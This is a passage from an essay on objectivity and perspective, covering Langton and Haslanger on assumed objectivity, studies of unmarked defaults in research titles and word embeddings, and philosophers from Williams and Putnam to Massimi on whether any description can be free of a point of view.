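The philosopher Rae Langton, in *Feminism in Epistemology* (2000), pointed out that complaining only that the norm of assumed objectivity harms women achieves little, because objectifiers can reply that it is good for them. She agrees with Haslanger that "one can be objective without being an objectifier", and gives gardening as a harmless case. But she wants to show that under inequality the norm also fails as a way of forming beliefs, which ought to worry anyone who claims to care about the truth.

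Langton takes part of her argument from Haslanger, who holds that people who follow the norm in an unequal society end up with false beliefs, such as that women are naturally bad at welding. Langton adds that they also form true beliefs that are still faulty, because the world has changed to fit the beliefs rather than the other way round.

Philosophers call this a matter of "direction of fit", and usually explain it with an example that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. By the end, the two lists may be identical. But if the man's list doesn't match his basket, he should change the basket's contents, while the detective should correct her list. Beliefs, like the detective's list, are supposed to be corrected to match the facts.

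Langton thinks that an objectifier's belief works like the shopping list. He wants women to be submissive, so he believes they are, and because he has power over them and acts on his belief, they submit. His belief is now true, though he didn't form it by finding anything out. Philosophers have traditionally held that knowledge requires justification as well as truth, and Langton argues that a belief formed this way is not justified.

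Lina Papadaki replied to Langton in *Women's Objectification and the Norm of Assumed Objectivity* (*Episteme*, 2008). She agrees that the norm produces false beliefs, but argues that Langton is wrong to blame it for true but unjustified beliefs.

The shipyard example suggests why she may be right. Suppose the founder decided that women couldn't weld before any woman had tried, and so barred them from the course. His belief came first and the facts followed, as Langton describes. But he didn't get that belief from assumed objectivity. That norm applies only to observed regularities, and he had observed none. The inspector did follow the norm. He believes that few women at the yard can weld because he has seen the results, and he would have believed otherwise if most of them had passed. He has fitted his belief to the world, as he should, and he goes wrong only when he adds "by nature".

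So Langton has found a real fault, but it lies in the founder's wishful thinking, not in the inspector's rule. She could still say that the norm helps the founder hide his wishful thinking, because once the results come in, he can cite them as his reason for a belief he would have held without them.

Langton and Papadaki both think the objectifier's beliefs about how women behave can be true. MacKinnon may have been more radical. Howard and Laskowski, in *Gender Unrealism*, read her as saying that gender is nothing more than how people think and talk about it, and that what passes for objective reality is really male reality. They think her ideas have had relatively little influence on analytic philosophers because of a reply by Haslanger, who insisted that what people believe to be real depends on their point of view but that what is real does not. Haslanger's position fits the shipyard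 case better. The women really did fail the test and really can't get the jobs, and they would gain little from hearing that this is true only from a male perspective.

### Would a competent scientist make this mistake?

Any competent statistician would spot the inspector's error. Training is a confounder, a factor connected both with being a man and with passing the test, and researchers routinely look for such factors before they draw conclusions. Khalifa makes this objection in his notes, where he calls assumed aperspectivity almost certainly too strong because most rational people know that some correlations are spurious. If he is right, Haslanger may have criticised a norm that nobody defends.

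She concedes much of this. In her conclusion, she says that the norm "does not capture a broad range of philosophical ideals of rationality". She adds that philosophers who rely on observed regularities are notoriously unwilling to attribute natures to things.

The student suggests that she could drop the talk of natures and have observers treat a genuine regularity as a guide to future behaviour. But the inspector would then predict that women will keep failing the test, and he would be right as long as the yard acted on his prediction. Women would still be shut out of the course, and his accurate predictions would seem to justify excluding them, even though he no longer held a false belief about their nature.

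The objection shows that Haslanger hasn't described scientific method, but not that checking for confounders always solves the problem. If all 200 men had taken the course, there would be no untrained men to compare with the women, and nobody could tell from the yard's figures whether the women failed because they were women or because they were untrained. A careful researcher would say that she didn't know. To find out, she would need to find another yard that trains women or persuade this one to train them.

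The University of Oxford notes raise this difficulty against Langton, who says that assumed objectivity is harmless in the garden but harmful when men apply it to women. The notes question how we could know this in advance. According to them, the only way to discover that power has produced some regularity is to stop treating people as objects and see what happens. If so, every use of objectivity is suspect, even in gardening, which is MacKinnon's position.

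This goes too far. The 40 untrained men give us evidence while the ban is still in force. That evidence is imperfect, because men who skip the course may be less keen on welding than the women who turn up for the test, but it still counts heavily against the inspector. A man who reports that his servants are naturally obedient has power over them and something to gain from the finding. His report needs much more checking than the gardener's, because fear could explain his servants' obedience but not the scorching of her ferns.

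Researchers also check only the factors they think of. The ban is easy to find because it is written in the yard's rules, but it is harder to notice that some of the untrained men learned to weld from their fathers, who never thought of teaching their daughters. Researchers who grew up in such families may not think to ask about this, and may report a difference between untrained men and women as if they had ruled out every other explanation.

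Most people who draw conclusions from regularities aren't researchers. A foreman who has watched apprentices for thirty years may be sure he knows who makes a good welder, and call himself objective because he goes only by what he has seen. Haslanger's norm describes him much better than it does a statistician. Her essay is philosophy, and how many people reason as he does is an empirical question; even a sympathetic student on the Middlebury course called the essay "somewhat armchairish". But the foreman's mistake is that he has done less than objectivity requires, and he can correct it by asking what the apprentices had been taught before he met them.

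## What evidence shows that neutral defaults belong to particular groups?

Suppose a psychologist in Chicago finds that adults who live near a park are happier than adults who don't. She could title her article "The role of green space in the mental wellbeing of adults" or change the ending to "American adults". Warren (2020), in *Researchers assume white Americans are more representative of humankind than other groups*, notes that only the longer title suggests the result might not hold in India. Both titles are honest, but a psychologist in Delhi who ran the same study would be much more likely to put "Indian" in hers.

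Americans are the unmarked category here. Critics of neutral objectivity need evidence that such defaults are widespread and that people fail to notice them. Titles are convenient evidence because researchers can count thousands of them. Psychologists have also used experiments to test whom people trust to be objective and how people behave when they feel objective themselves.

### Whose country goes in the title?

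Cheon, Melani and Hong (2020), whose work Warren summarises, collected 2,088 titles that named the nationality, culture, ethnicity or race of the people studied, from 49 prominent psychology journals. Of these titles, 50.5% named a group from outside the "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) countries, 34.8% named a group from a WEIRD country other than the United States, and only 14.7% named Americans.

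These percentages don't measure how often psychologists name a group when they study it. But most psychology samples are American, so if researchers named every nationality at the same rate, Americans would fill most of the list. Samples in British journals are lopsided too. In *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026) examined 1,293 samples in journals of the British Psychological Society from 2021 to 2023. Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa together supplied 8.7% of them.

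Cheon and his colleagues also looked at 945 titles that named a minority group within a country. Most (85.4%) came from the United States, but the researchers found only 32 titles that named white Americans. The comparison is a little unfair, because an American sample not restricted by race will usually include some people who aren't white, so "white Americans" would be the wrong label. "Americans" would be accurate, but titles seldom include that either.

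Castro Torres and Alburez-Gutierrez (2022), in *North and South*, directly measured how often article titles across the social sciences name the country studied. They used a program to search the titles and abstracts of English-language articles from 1996 to 2020 in Scopus, a large database of journals, for country names and words like "Colombian". They found 560,893 articles whose abstracts named at least one country, then checked whether the title named it too.

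About 42% of articles about Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand named the country in the title, compared with 69% of articles about China. After adjusting for title length, number of authors, year and field, the researchers estimated that a baseline article about the United States would name the country in its title 23% of the time, compared with 40% for the United Kingdom and 68% for Russia.

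Whether an article named the country it was about depended much more on the country than on where the first author worked. Articles about other regions were between 1.39 and 1.62 times as likely to name the country as articles about Europe and North America. But a first author at an African university was only 1.08 times as likely to name it as a European or North American author, other things being equal. So researchers in Africa and Europe largely follow the same convention. We would expect this of an outlook that passes for common sense, since the people it disadvantages follow it too.

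The figures probably understate the gap. The researchers excluded about half of the articles with abstracts because those abstracts named no country, and earlier work had found that authors who study Western countries often omit the country from the abstract as well. The program made some mistakes, but two assistants who checked 2,510 records by hand found that it had caught 94.3% of the titles that named a country.

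Castro Torres (2024), in *Revisiting North-South Disparities in Naming Practices*, repeated the exercise with 11.9 million articles from 1960 to 2024. He used OpenAlex, an open database that covers more languages and more of the world than Scopus, and found larger gaps than the earlier study had. In psychology, articles about sub-Saharan Africa were more than three times as likely to name the country as articles about the United States. The gaps in history were smaller and seemed to narrow after 2005. Smaller gaps make sense there, because historians rarely claim to have discovered something about people in general.

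One of the original researchers ran this replication with the same method, so it can't reveal a flaw in the method. But *To Whom National Culture Matters*, an analysis of social psychology and related fields from 1990 to 2020, confirms the gap. It also shows some improvement, as psychologists now name countries more often than in 1990.

### Superiority or just the readership?

Castro Torres and Alburez-Gutierrez think the gap comes from Eurocentrism, an implicit belief that findings about rich Western countries apply more generally than findings about other places. But they counted words, and authors may leave out a country's name without holding that belief.

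The most obvious rival explanation is that authors write for their main audience. A London newspaper refers to "the prime minister" without adding "British" because its readers know which country is meant, not because its editor thinks Britain is the norm. Americans probably make up a large share of the readers of English-language journals, so an author may leave out "American" for the same reason, and add "Kenyan" because readers won't otherwise know where she did the work.

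Some of the evidence fits this explanation poorly. In the OpenAlex data, psychology, political science, geography and economics articles mention China more than any other country, and Chinese researchers presumably read many of them, yet authors name China far more often than they name the United States. Castro Torres and Alburez-Gutierrez suggest another reason: good data on China used to be scarce in English, so authors may have advertised it as a novelty. They also found that countries that dominate research in their region, such as Brazil, India and South Africa, often have lower naming rates than their neighbours, possibly because of their prestige or the size of their readership.

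Journals in other languages would provide a better test. If the audience sets the default, Brazilian authors who write in Portuguese for other Brazilians should leave "Brazil" out of their titles. If Eurocentrism sets it, they should still name Brazil but leave out "American" when they write about the United States. The first study covered only English-language articles, so we can't tell from it which of these happens.

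Even if the audience explanation is right, the default still belongs to a particular group, the readers whom authors have in mind, though we may judge how much blame anyone deserves differently. *It is OK to be a WEIRD science*, a Replication Index blog post, argues that there is nothing wrong with Western researchers studying Western people to help Western societies, and adds that "Local knowledge is not lesser knowledge." I agree that a psychologist may write for a local audience, as a newspaper editor may, but she has to be clear that she is doing so. Readers of a London newspaper know which prime minister it means, but someone in Lagos who reads a title about "adults" can't tell whether it includes her.

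Counting can show that defaults are uneven, but not which are unjust. Whether a default is unjust depends on who relies on it and what happens to them when it doesn't fit.

### Does a label put readers off?

Uneven naming might not matter much if naming a country does no harm. Kahalon, Klein and colleagues (2021) examined whether it does in *Mentioning the Sample's Country in the Article's Title Leads to Bias*, starting with 855 articles that four social psychology journals published from 2015 to 2017.

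| Where the sample came from | Articles | Country in the title | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 580 | 34 | 5.9% |
| Other WEIRD countries | 235 | 21 | 8.9% |
| Non-WEIRD countries | 40 | 19 | 47.5% |

The gap is very large, although the bottom row is based on only 40 articles. The team also chose journals with a reputation for being more inclusive than most, including two that specialise in gender.

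They then looked up how often other scholars had cited each article. Articles that named a country had fewer citations, and the link was statistically significant in 21 of the 27 versions of the analysis. In a follow-up comparison, naming the country was associated with fewer citations for samples from outside the United States but not for American samples.

This doesn't prove that the label drove readers away. An author may name Turkey in her title because her study is about something specific to Turkey, and fewer people would need to cite such a study whatever its title.

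To deal with this problem, the team ran two experiments, with 188 students in the United States and 274 in Germany. Each student imagined choosing reading for an assignment on behaviour change and first rated the relevance of a single title. The title mentioned the United States, France, China or no country, but was otherwise identical. The team had predicted that naming a country would lower the ratings, but the differences were not statistically significant in either experiment.

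Next, the students saw a made-up page of search results with eight titles and picked two. Two titles mentioned the United States, two mentioned other WEIRD countries (France and Italy), two mentioned Japan and China, and two mentioned no country. Here the students did have preferences. Someone picking at random has about a 4% chance of choosing both titles from a given pair. Among the Americans, 19% chose both titles about the United States. Among the Germans, who had no title about Germany to choose, 22% chose both titles with no country.

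The researchers conclude that people like to read about their own country and otherwise prefer findings that sound general. They think the students showed no conscious wish to discriminate, since the preferences appeared only when titles competed with each other. That seems plausible, because a reader can find a paper about China relevant and still rank it third when she is choosing only two.

I'd be cautious about the result. The eight titles came from real articles, so they differed in more than the country, and with only two titles of each kind, one interesting topic could have influenced the choices. The participants were also students, mostly undergraduates, not researchers who decide what to cite.

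In both experiments, the students chose France and Italy about as rarely as China and Japan, so the result isn't evidence of a prejudice against non-Western countries. If the experiment is right, the unfairness arises because readers tend to skip titles that name a foreign country, and authors who study non-Western countries are the ones who usually name them. An editor who asks an author to add "in Ghana" to her title may want to draw attention to her work but end up reducing it. Kahalon and her colleagues suggest that authors put the country in the abstract instead, though Castro Torres and Alburez-Gutierrez would probably prefer that more titles include "in the United States".

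### Does "people" mean men?

Small experiments suggest that people treat men as the default human being. When researchers ask for an example of a person, participants describe more men than women. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, looked for the same pattern in over 630 billion words from nearly three billion web pages, mostly in English.

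Their method relies on the idea that words with similar meanings appear near similar words. If someone says that Joe boiled water in the "balak" for his tea, you can guess that a balak is a kind of kettle, because you have seen "kettle" near "boiled" and "tea" before. A program can apply this idea to a collection of text by giving each word a list of 300 numbers that reflect which other words occur around it. Researchers can then compare two lists to get a score, which is close to 1 if people use the words in nearly the same contexts and close to 0 if the contexts are unrelated. "Scientist" and "researcher" score 0.767, while "scientist" and "instead" score 0.036.

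Bailey and her colleagues listed 30 words for people (such as "somebody" and "humanity"), 38 for women and 36 for men. The words for people scored higher with the words for men than with the words for women. The average difference was 0.017, which is small next to the gap between "researcher" and "instead", but it is a little under half a standard deviation, which psychologists conventionally call medium. The paper's title is therefore too strong, since writers treat "people" as slightly closer to "men" than to "women", not as equivalent to "men".

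I find another of their results more interesting. They compared the words for women and men with words for stereotypically female and male character traits. The words for women scored higher with traits like "compassionate" than with traits like "brave", while the words for men scored about equally with both. This fits the idea of an unmarked category, which predicts that writers describe men with the full range of human traits and women more often with stereotypically female ones. The trait results are only just significant, with p-values of 0.039 and 0.049 for two lists of traits, but a similar test on 252 verbs gave a much clearer result.

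The team checked other explanations for the pattern. English speakers sometimes use "he" for a person of unknown sex, which would pull "he" towards "person", but the pattern remained when the team removed words like this. The words for men also did not occur significantly more often than the words for women. The pattern appeared again with a different program for scoring the words, and in a separate collection of medical research and clinical notes.

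Men may have written most of the text, which could explain the bias, but the researchers couldn't separate the writers by sex. They suspect that this isn't the whole explanation, because men probably wrote an even larger share of the medical text and the bias there was about the same size. They also tested only English, and results might differ in a language like Turkish, whose grammar doesn't mark gender.

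It's also hard to infer what anyone thinks from the scores. Writers may use "people" and "men" in similar contexts because they assume that a typical person is a man, or because men held most of the public positions they write about. In the second case the text would reflect who had power, and a writer could contribute to the pattern without making that assumption. Most writers presumably don't know they are contributing to it, since a difference of 0.017 can't be seen in any one sentence.

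### The egg and the sperm

*The Egg and the Sperm* (1991), by the American anthropologist Emily Martin, examines how biology textbooks described human reproduction. It gives a well-known example of how a default gets into the content of a science, which word counts can't show.

The biology textbooks Emily Martin studied portrayed sperm as active and eggs as passive. The egg drifted or was carried along, while the sperm swam, burrowed and penetrated. The textbooks also marvelled at the number of sperm a man produces but treated a woman's unused eggs as waste. Martin calculated that for each baby, a woman wastes about two hundred eggs and a man wastes more than a trillion sperm.

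Biologists at Johns Hopkins University measured how hard sperm push and found that the forward thrust is very weak, while the head moves from side to side with about ten times as much force. On its own, a sperm would be more likely to break away from the egg than to drill into it. It stays because molecules on the egg's surface hold it there. Martin noticed that researchers who knew the egg played this active part still wrote as though the sperm were in charge. Others described the egg as active but made it sound like a predator that traps its victim.

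Her case illustrates how a shared assumption can go unnoticed. The authors didn't mean to disparage the egg. They applied a familiar story about men and women to the cells, and it seemed to fit well enough that they didn't question it.

But we can't tell from one case how common this is, and Martin picked her textbooks because they made her point. It's also unclear whether the story delayed the discovery or only made the prose misleading. Biologists measured the force with which sperm push and found that it was weak, a result that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about men and women. Anyone who argues from this case that neutral description is impossible has to explain why measurement worked so well against the bias.

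### Who seems objective, and who feels it?

Crenshaw described a Black law student whose classmates treated her as an interested party. Similarly, Thai, Lizzio-Wilson and Selvanathan (2021) studied how the public sees researchers who study prejudice against their own group in *Public Perceptions of Prejudice Research*. People credited these researchers with understanding the subject, but also suspected them of bias.

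It can be reasonable to suspect someone who has a stake in the result, but a man who studies sexism also has a stake, because he may be more comfortable if he finds little of it.

People are also poor judges of their own neutrality. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) named this the "bias blind spot". Students in their study rated themselves as less prone than the average American to various biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. In another experiment, the researchers told people who had rated themselves above their peers that most people do this, and most still insisted that their own ratings were accurate.

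Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) published their plans in advance, repeated two of the original experiments with 969 people in all, and found the blind spot again.

However, it supports only half of the critics' case, because nearly everyone seems to have the blind spot, not just members of dominant groups. A critic could reply that members of subordinate groups lose more of the blind spot over time, as the Muslim child in a mostly Christian town does. That's plausible, but the blind spot experiments didn't test it.

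In *"I Think It, Therefore It's True"*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2007) tested whether feeling objective changes how people act. They had some participants think about how objective they were before evaluating either a man or an equally qualified woman for a job associated with men. These participants favoured male applicants more than other participants did. The effect was strongest among people who already believed in gender stereotypes or had been subtly reminded of them.

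Uhlmann and Cohen's explanation, summed up in their title "I think it, therefore it's true," is that people who feel objective trust whatever comes to mind, including stereotypes. With less confidence in their objectivity, they might have questioned their first impressions.

I would like to believe this result, partly because it explains the head teacher with the Christian calendar so neatly, and that is a good reason to be careful with it. Psychologists have since failed to replicate many experiments from that period in which a small prompt changed people's behaviour, so I have much less confidence in this result than in the blind spot. It also concerns only the feeling of being objective. Participants hadn't become more objective by thinking about it, so the experiment gives no reason to avoid careful attention to evidence. If anything, it is a reason for employers to rely less on how fair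 they feel and more on arrangements such as hiding applicants' names.

### What chart designers mean by "neutral"

Interviews can show how people whose jobs require neutrality understand the word, which experiments reveal little about. Dhawka and Dasgupta (2025), in *The Social Construction of Visualizations*, interviewed 17 designers in the United States, 12 of them white, who make charts about race and gender. They asked the designers about neutrality without defining it, and the answers varied widely.

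One designer described neutrality as "stepping out of the picture". Another, who works for a government agency, said the job was to be objective but not necessarily neutral. A third associated neutrality with doing nothing. A data journalist said that what society calls neutral is often "the White cis male version of events" ("cis" means not transgender). Another journalist, who had worked on coverage of the war in Gaza, wondered why a newsroom that called itself neutral trusted Israeli data but not data from Gaza.

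The designers also knew that some defaults are in the data before they start work. The US census offers two answers to its question about sex, so a designer can plot its figures perfectly and still leave out everyone who fits neither. Designers can't chart people who aren't in the data, but they can sometimes draw attention to the gap. One designer charting women of colour with hit albums found no Asian women in the data and left a blank space where they would have been.

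Prock, Bertini and Correll (2026), in *Charting the Moral Universe*, interviewed 20 experienced designers, researchers and teachers about their work. Honesty came up as a value in 18 of the interviews, objectivity in 11 and neutrality in 7. These counts are rough, because the researchers had to interpret what people said and had chosen many of the interviewees for their work on ethics. One interviewee said "I aspire to disappear", which is close to the ideal of the featureless observer. Others thought it dangerous to pretend that the designer doesn't matter.

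Several people in both groups said that nobody can be perfectly neutral or objective. They may be right, but their opinions are not evidence for it. The interviews do show that many people who make "neutral" charts have noticed some of their own defaults, which complicates the claim that defaults always go unnoticed. But one of Dhawka and Dasgupta's designers said that asking colleagues to check a chart helps only so far, because they are "disproportionately likely to be like me".

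Testing assumptions on different groups of people can reveal defaults that a whole profession has missed. Saharan, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Reflection on the Values and Assumptions in Data Visualization*, found that five influential books on charts and graphics tend to rely on the assumption that everyone's eyes work in much the same way. One such assumption is that any viewer shown only parts of a triangle's outline will see the whole triangle, just as a reader sees a trend in a scatter of dots. They describe a recent experiment by Kroupin and his team in which most people from cities saw the shape but most people from rural villages didn't.

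## Can any description of the world be free of a point of view?

A church and a lighthouse stand on a west-facing coast. A sailor at sea says that the church is to the left of the lighthouse, while a shepherd inland says that it is to the right. A surveyor writes that the church is 400 metres north of the lighthouse. She also worked from a particular place and had her own reasons for measuring those buildings. But her sentence is true whether the sailor or the shepherd says it.

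Everyone who describes the world does so from a point of view, but this doesn't by itself show that the content of the description depends on that point of view.

Two descriptions can start from different points and still agree on some facts. Suppose a surveyor draws a grid in metres with a lighthouse at (0, 0), a church at (0, 400) and an inn at (300, 0). Her colleague puts the inn at (0, 0) instead, so the church is at (−300, 400) on his grid. Each chose a starting point for convenience, and their coordinates for the church differ. But both can work out that the church is 500 metres from the inn, because that is the square root of 300² + 400² on either grid.

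Williams's absolute conception has to be free of much more than the surveyor's position. Investigators with other senses and interests are supposed to be able to reach it, so it may have to leave out concepts such as "church", which creatures without religion might not have. Even distance depends on the observer's motion. According to Einstein's special theory of relativity, observers moving very fast relative to each other will measure different distances between the same two events, but they will all agree on the spacetime interval, which combines distance and time. Physicists therefore replaced a description that had seemed free of perspective with one that depended on perspective less.

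### Why would strangers agree?

Williams's main evidence for perspective-free content was the way scientists come to agree. As Cottingham explains, Williams took the idea from the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who wrote in 1871 that each person's thinking contains something accidental but that opinion "universally tends in the long run to a definite form".

Agreement alone is weak evidence that a description is free of a point of view. If every country came to drive on the right, we would explain it by trade and convenience, without supposing that the right was the correct side. But when laboratories around the world get the same figure for the charge of an electron, it is hard to explain their agreement without mentioning the electron. According to Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, Williams thought we can hope that people will accept a true scientific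 judgement because it is true, but we have to explain a shared moral judgement by history or anthropology. Someone who calls a man unfaithful may be right, since he did break his promise, but she has the concept of infidelity because of the society she lives in.

Real convergence is messier than this. In a 1974 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman said that Robert Millikan's early figure for the electron's charge was slightly too low because Millikan had used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. Later experimenters' figures rose only gradually because, Feynman said, they searched harder for mistakes when a result was far from Millikan's than when it was close. Deference to an eminent man slowed the physicists down, but it can't explain why their figures kept moving away from his.

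Cottingham raises a deeper worry, that scientists might agree only because they have the same sort of brain. Williams thought that natural selection had produced the human mind, and selection favours beliefs that help an animal survive, whether or not they are true. Descartes could reply that God would not give us a deceptive intellect, but Williams couldn't. Cottingham is not fully reassured by the answer that an animal with too many false beliefs would soon die. That answer is more convincing for beliefs about predators than for beliefs about electrons. Still, an experiment can contradict a physicist's prediction however her brain evolved. Nobody has tested the part of Williams's claim about investigators very different from us, since we haven't met any.

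### Adding descriptions together

A. W. Moore's *Points of View* (1997) argues, without relying on agreement among scientists, that a description can be free of any point of view. Moore calls a representation "absolute" if its content can be combined with that of any other representation by simple addition. If a sailor says the church is on the left and a shepherd says it is on the right, both may be correct, but "the church is on the left and on the right" is not a truth. "The church is 400 metres from the lighthouse" and "the church is 500 metres from the inn" can be joined into one true statement.

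Roughly, Moore assumes that our representations are of a world that is there anyway, so two true ones can't really conflict. He then moves to wider and wider accounts, much as Williams did with A and B, and concludes that an account with no perspective must be possible. He doesn't claim that anyone has produced one or ever will.

Moore's argument has a gap near the end. There might be a wider account for every account but no widest one, just as every whole number has a larger one after it but there is no largest number. Moore needs his assumption of a single world to close this gap, and his opponents are unlikely to accept that assumption.

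The American philosopher Jerry Fodor made this last point in "Cat's Whiskers", his review of the book in the *London Review of Books*. He also thought that Moore had made objectivity look much harder than it is. "It's raining" is true in one place and false in another, but there is still a fact about whether it is raining here. Fodor's cat has long whiskers even when Fodor is out, and Fodor can say so without a theory of perspectives.

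This is a good answer to someone who thinks that no statement is simply true, but Williams already allowed that "grass is green" is simply true, and he wanted something more. Minow would ask what the whiskers are long compared with, and the answer is presumably other cats' whiskers. Fodor could remove the comparison by giving their length in centimetres, but he would still be using the concept of a whisker.

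### How many objects are there?

Hilary Putnam attacked the ideal in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), calling it a "God's Eye" point of view. On this view, the world consists of a fixed set of objects independent of our minds, and exactly one description of it is true and complete. Putnam thought we can ask what objects there are only once we have adopted some way of describing things.

He later illustrated this with a tiny world that contains only three particles, A, B and C. Most people would say it contains three objects. But some logicians hold that any objects, taken together, make up a further object, so they count seven: A, B, C, A+B, A+C, B+C and A+B+C. People also count the same things in different ways in everyday life. A shop lists a chess set as one item, but a child clearing it off the floor has to pick up 32 pieces and a board.

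"There are exactly three objects" and "there are exactly seven objects" can't both be true if "object" means the same in each. Putnam denied that the world itself determines which meaning we should use.

A defender of Williams can answer that the two counts are like the two grids. The logicians agree that exactly three of their seven objects have no smaller objects as parts, so each side can translate the other's count. Putnam would reply that translation works equally well in both directions, so we can't use it to decide which count gives the real number of objects. He is right about this, and the example is strong evidence against the idea that only one vocabulary is correct. But Williams doesn't need that idea. Both sides accept that there are three particles without parts, and their agreement doesn't depend on either side's senses or upbringing.

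In his Gifford Lectures, Putnam disputed Williams's decision to leave colour out of the absolute conception on the grounds that it depends on the viewer. Putnam replied that a red surface that looks grey to a colour-blind person is still red. He cited a theory on which a surface is green if it reflects little red light compared with light of other colours, which concerns surfaces and light, not people. He argued similarly that physicists had discovered what it is for one thing to be hotter than another, not that nothing is hot. If Putnam is right, the absolute conception includes more of the everyday world than Williams thought, but that is no reason to doubt that there is one.

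Putnam's other objection is stronger. Williams wanted the absolute conception to explain itself and all the perspectival pictures, but Putnam argued that even physicists with a finished theory could predict only that certain marks will appear on paper and certain noises will come out of mouths. Physics has no concept of a mark being *about* something, so physicists can't explain in their own terms how a mark could describe anything, let alone describe it with bias. Williams saw part of the difficulty, and wrote that the conception would help explain such things "to us, though not necessarily to those alien investigators". Putnam asked whether it was then only our local perspective that there is an absolute conception. Williams had no good answer, which undermines his hope that one description could account for all the rest. The objection doesn't refute his narrower claim that the electron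 has the same charge whoever measures it.

### Looking through a theory

Scientists could also agree because they share a theory that shapes what they observe. The American historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that observation is "theory-laden" in this way. Scientists work within a paradigm, a set of problems, methods and assumptions that their community takes for granted.

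The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates Kuhn's claim into two parts, one about words and one about perception. "Mass" means something different in Newton's physics and in Einstein's, so a report of an object's mass is not neutral between them. At sunset, the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who thought the Earth stood still, saw the sun go down, while Johannes Kepler, who thought the Earth moved, saw the horizon come up. Kuhn wrote that scientists with different paradigms are "practicing in different worlds".

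Kepler worked from Brahe's records. He found an orbit for Mars that matched them to within eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon, but he trusted Brahe's figures enough to reject it and eventually arrived at an ellipse. The two men disagreed about whether the Earth moves, but not about where Mars had appeared in the sky. Brahe's figures relied on some theory, since he had to allow for the way the atmosphere bends light, but they were independent enough of the theory in dispute to count as evidence about it.

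Such common ground is harder to find when the instrument is new. The sociologist Harry Collins described a circle in which physicists know that a detector works if it gives correct results, but need a working detector to know which results are correct. From studying attempts to detect gravitational waves in the 1970s, he concluded that scientists get out of the circle partly through their careers and their community's interests. Allan Franklin, a physicist who became a philosopher of science, replied that they do it by calibrating their apparatus and ruling out sources of error.

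Later events favour Franklin. In 2015, two detectors about 3,000 kilometres apart in the United States registered the same brief signal within a hundredth of a second of each other. Its shape matched what physicists had calculated from Einstein's theory for two merging black holes. The teams had checked the detectors by moving their mirrors known distances, which doesn't require anyone to have seen a gravitational wave first. Collins may still be right about the 1970s, when the physicists had much less evidence.

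### Dogs, birds and atomic nuclei

Some philosophers agree with Kuhn that all scientific knowledge comes from a perspective but still hold that there is one real world. Ronald Giere defended this view, called perspectival realism, in *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006), using colour vision as his model.

Most people have three kinds of colour-sensitive cell in their eyes, while dogs have two and many birds have four. A red ball in green grass stands out to us but much less to a dog, and birds can see ultraviolet markings that we miss. Putnam would say that the colour-blind viewer makes a mistake. Giere thought that each animal sees colours from its own perspective and that none sees the "real" ones, though each responds to real differences in the light. Giere's view seems fairer, because a person who says that two petals are the same colour may be missing a difference that is obvious to a bird,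 and we don't usually call that an error.

Giere extended this to scientific instruments, and then to theories. Infrared and gamma-ray telescopes produce different pictures of the same galaxy. Ashton's *Scientific Perspectives, Feminist Standpoints, and Non-Silly Relativism* explains that Giere compared scientific models to maps. The London Underground map and a street map show different distances between stations, but passengers can rely on the first and pedestrians on the second.

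Michela Massimi developed the view in *Perspectival Realism* (2022), using atomic nuclei as one of her cases. Physicists sometimes model a nucleus as a drop of liquid, which helps explain how it can split in two. They also model it as a set of particles that move almost independently in shells, which explains why nuclei with certain numbers of particles are especially stable. Taken literally, the two models are incompatible. Massimi holds that physicists learn about the nucleus by reasoning with both, though neither shows it as it is in itself.

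Critics say that this view has to collapse into either realism or relativism. Physicists can say that the drop model describes the overall energy of a nucleus well and the shell model describes the arrangement of its particles well. This seems to be an ordinary realist account of a nucleus that two models partly describe. But if nobody can say anything about the nucleus except from within some perspective, then the claim that one perspective is better than another also comes from a perspective, which looks like relativism.

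Ashton willingly accepts the second alternative. Because Giere admitted that his own claims were perspectival, she thinks he was a relativist about justification, though not one who thought all perspectives equally good. Massimi rejects the relativist label. She proposes that each perspective sets its own standards and that scientists in other perspectives can judge how well it has met them, so that scientists aren't the only judges of their own success.

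Colour vision is the best case for a middle position, because the eye contributes to what we see. Maps are a weaker case, because we can compare the Underground map with a more accurate description of the city and explain exactly how the map distorts distances. Physicists can't compare their models with the nucleus as easily, but that may show only that they don't know enough yet.

### One world or many?

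Most of these writers argue about descriptions and assume that the facts themselves have no point of view. DeBrota and List (2026) question this assumption in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*. They define objectivism as the claims that reality is a single world, that its facts are consistent with each other, and that each fact holds outright, not relative to something else.

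The first challenge comes from consciousness. While writing, Christian List was looking at a beige computer screen. He could say "I am seeing a beige screen", and a reader looking elsewhere could truthfully deny it of herself. The two statements are consistent if we restate them as facts about List and about the reader. But Nagel pointed out in 1965 that a complete impersonal account of the world would leave out "the fact that I am Thomas Nagel". If there are such irreducibly first-personal facts, and more than one person is conscious, then the facts can't all hold outright in one consistent world. We would have to say that they hold only relative to a person, that reality is made of fragments that don't fit together, or that each conscious being has a separate subjective world.

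Most philosophers avoid the choice by denying that there are first-personal facts. On their view, when List says "I am seeing a beige screen", he is stating the impersonal fact that List is seeing one. In *Points of View*, Moore likewise argues that representations can be perspectival but facts can't. DeBrota and List concede that if consciousness were the only problem, giving up objectivism might seem too drastic.

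DeBrota and List add a second challenge from quantum mechanics. Physicists can prepare two particles together, send them far apart and measure each one. John Bell proved in 1964 that the results can't match as closely as quantum mechanics predicts if three assumptions are all true: distant events don't affect each other, the experimenters' choices of what to measure are independent of the particles and of each other, and each result is an objective fact. Quantum mechanics therefore requires at least one of these assumptions to be false. DeBrota and List divide the third into the claim that results are facts of some kind and the three claims of objectivism. Physicists who want to keep everything else must give up part of objectivism. Carlo Rovelli, for example, holds that a result is a fact only relative to the system that took part in the measurement.

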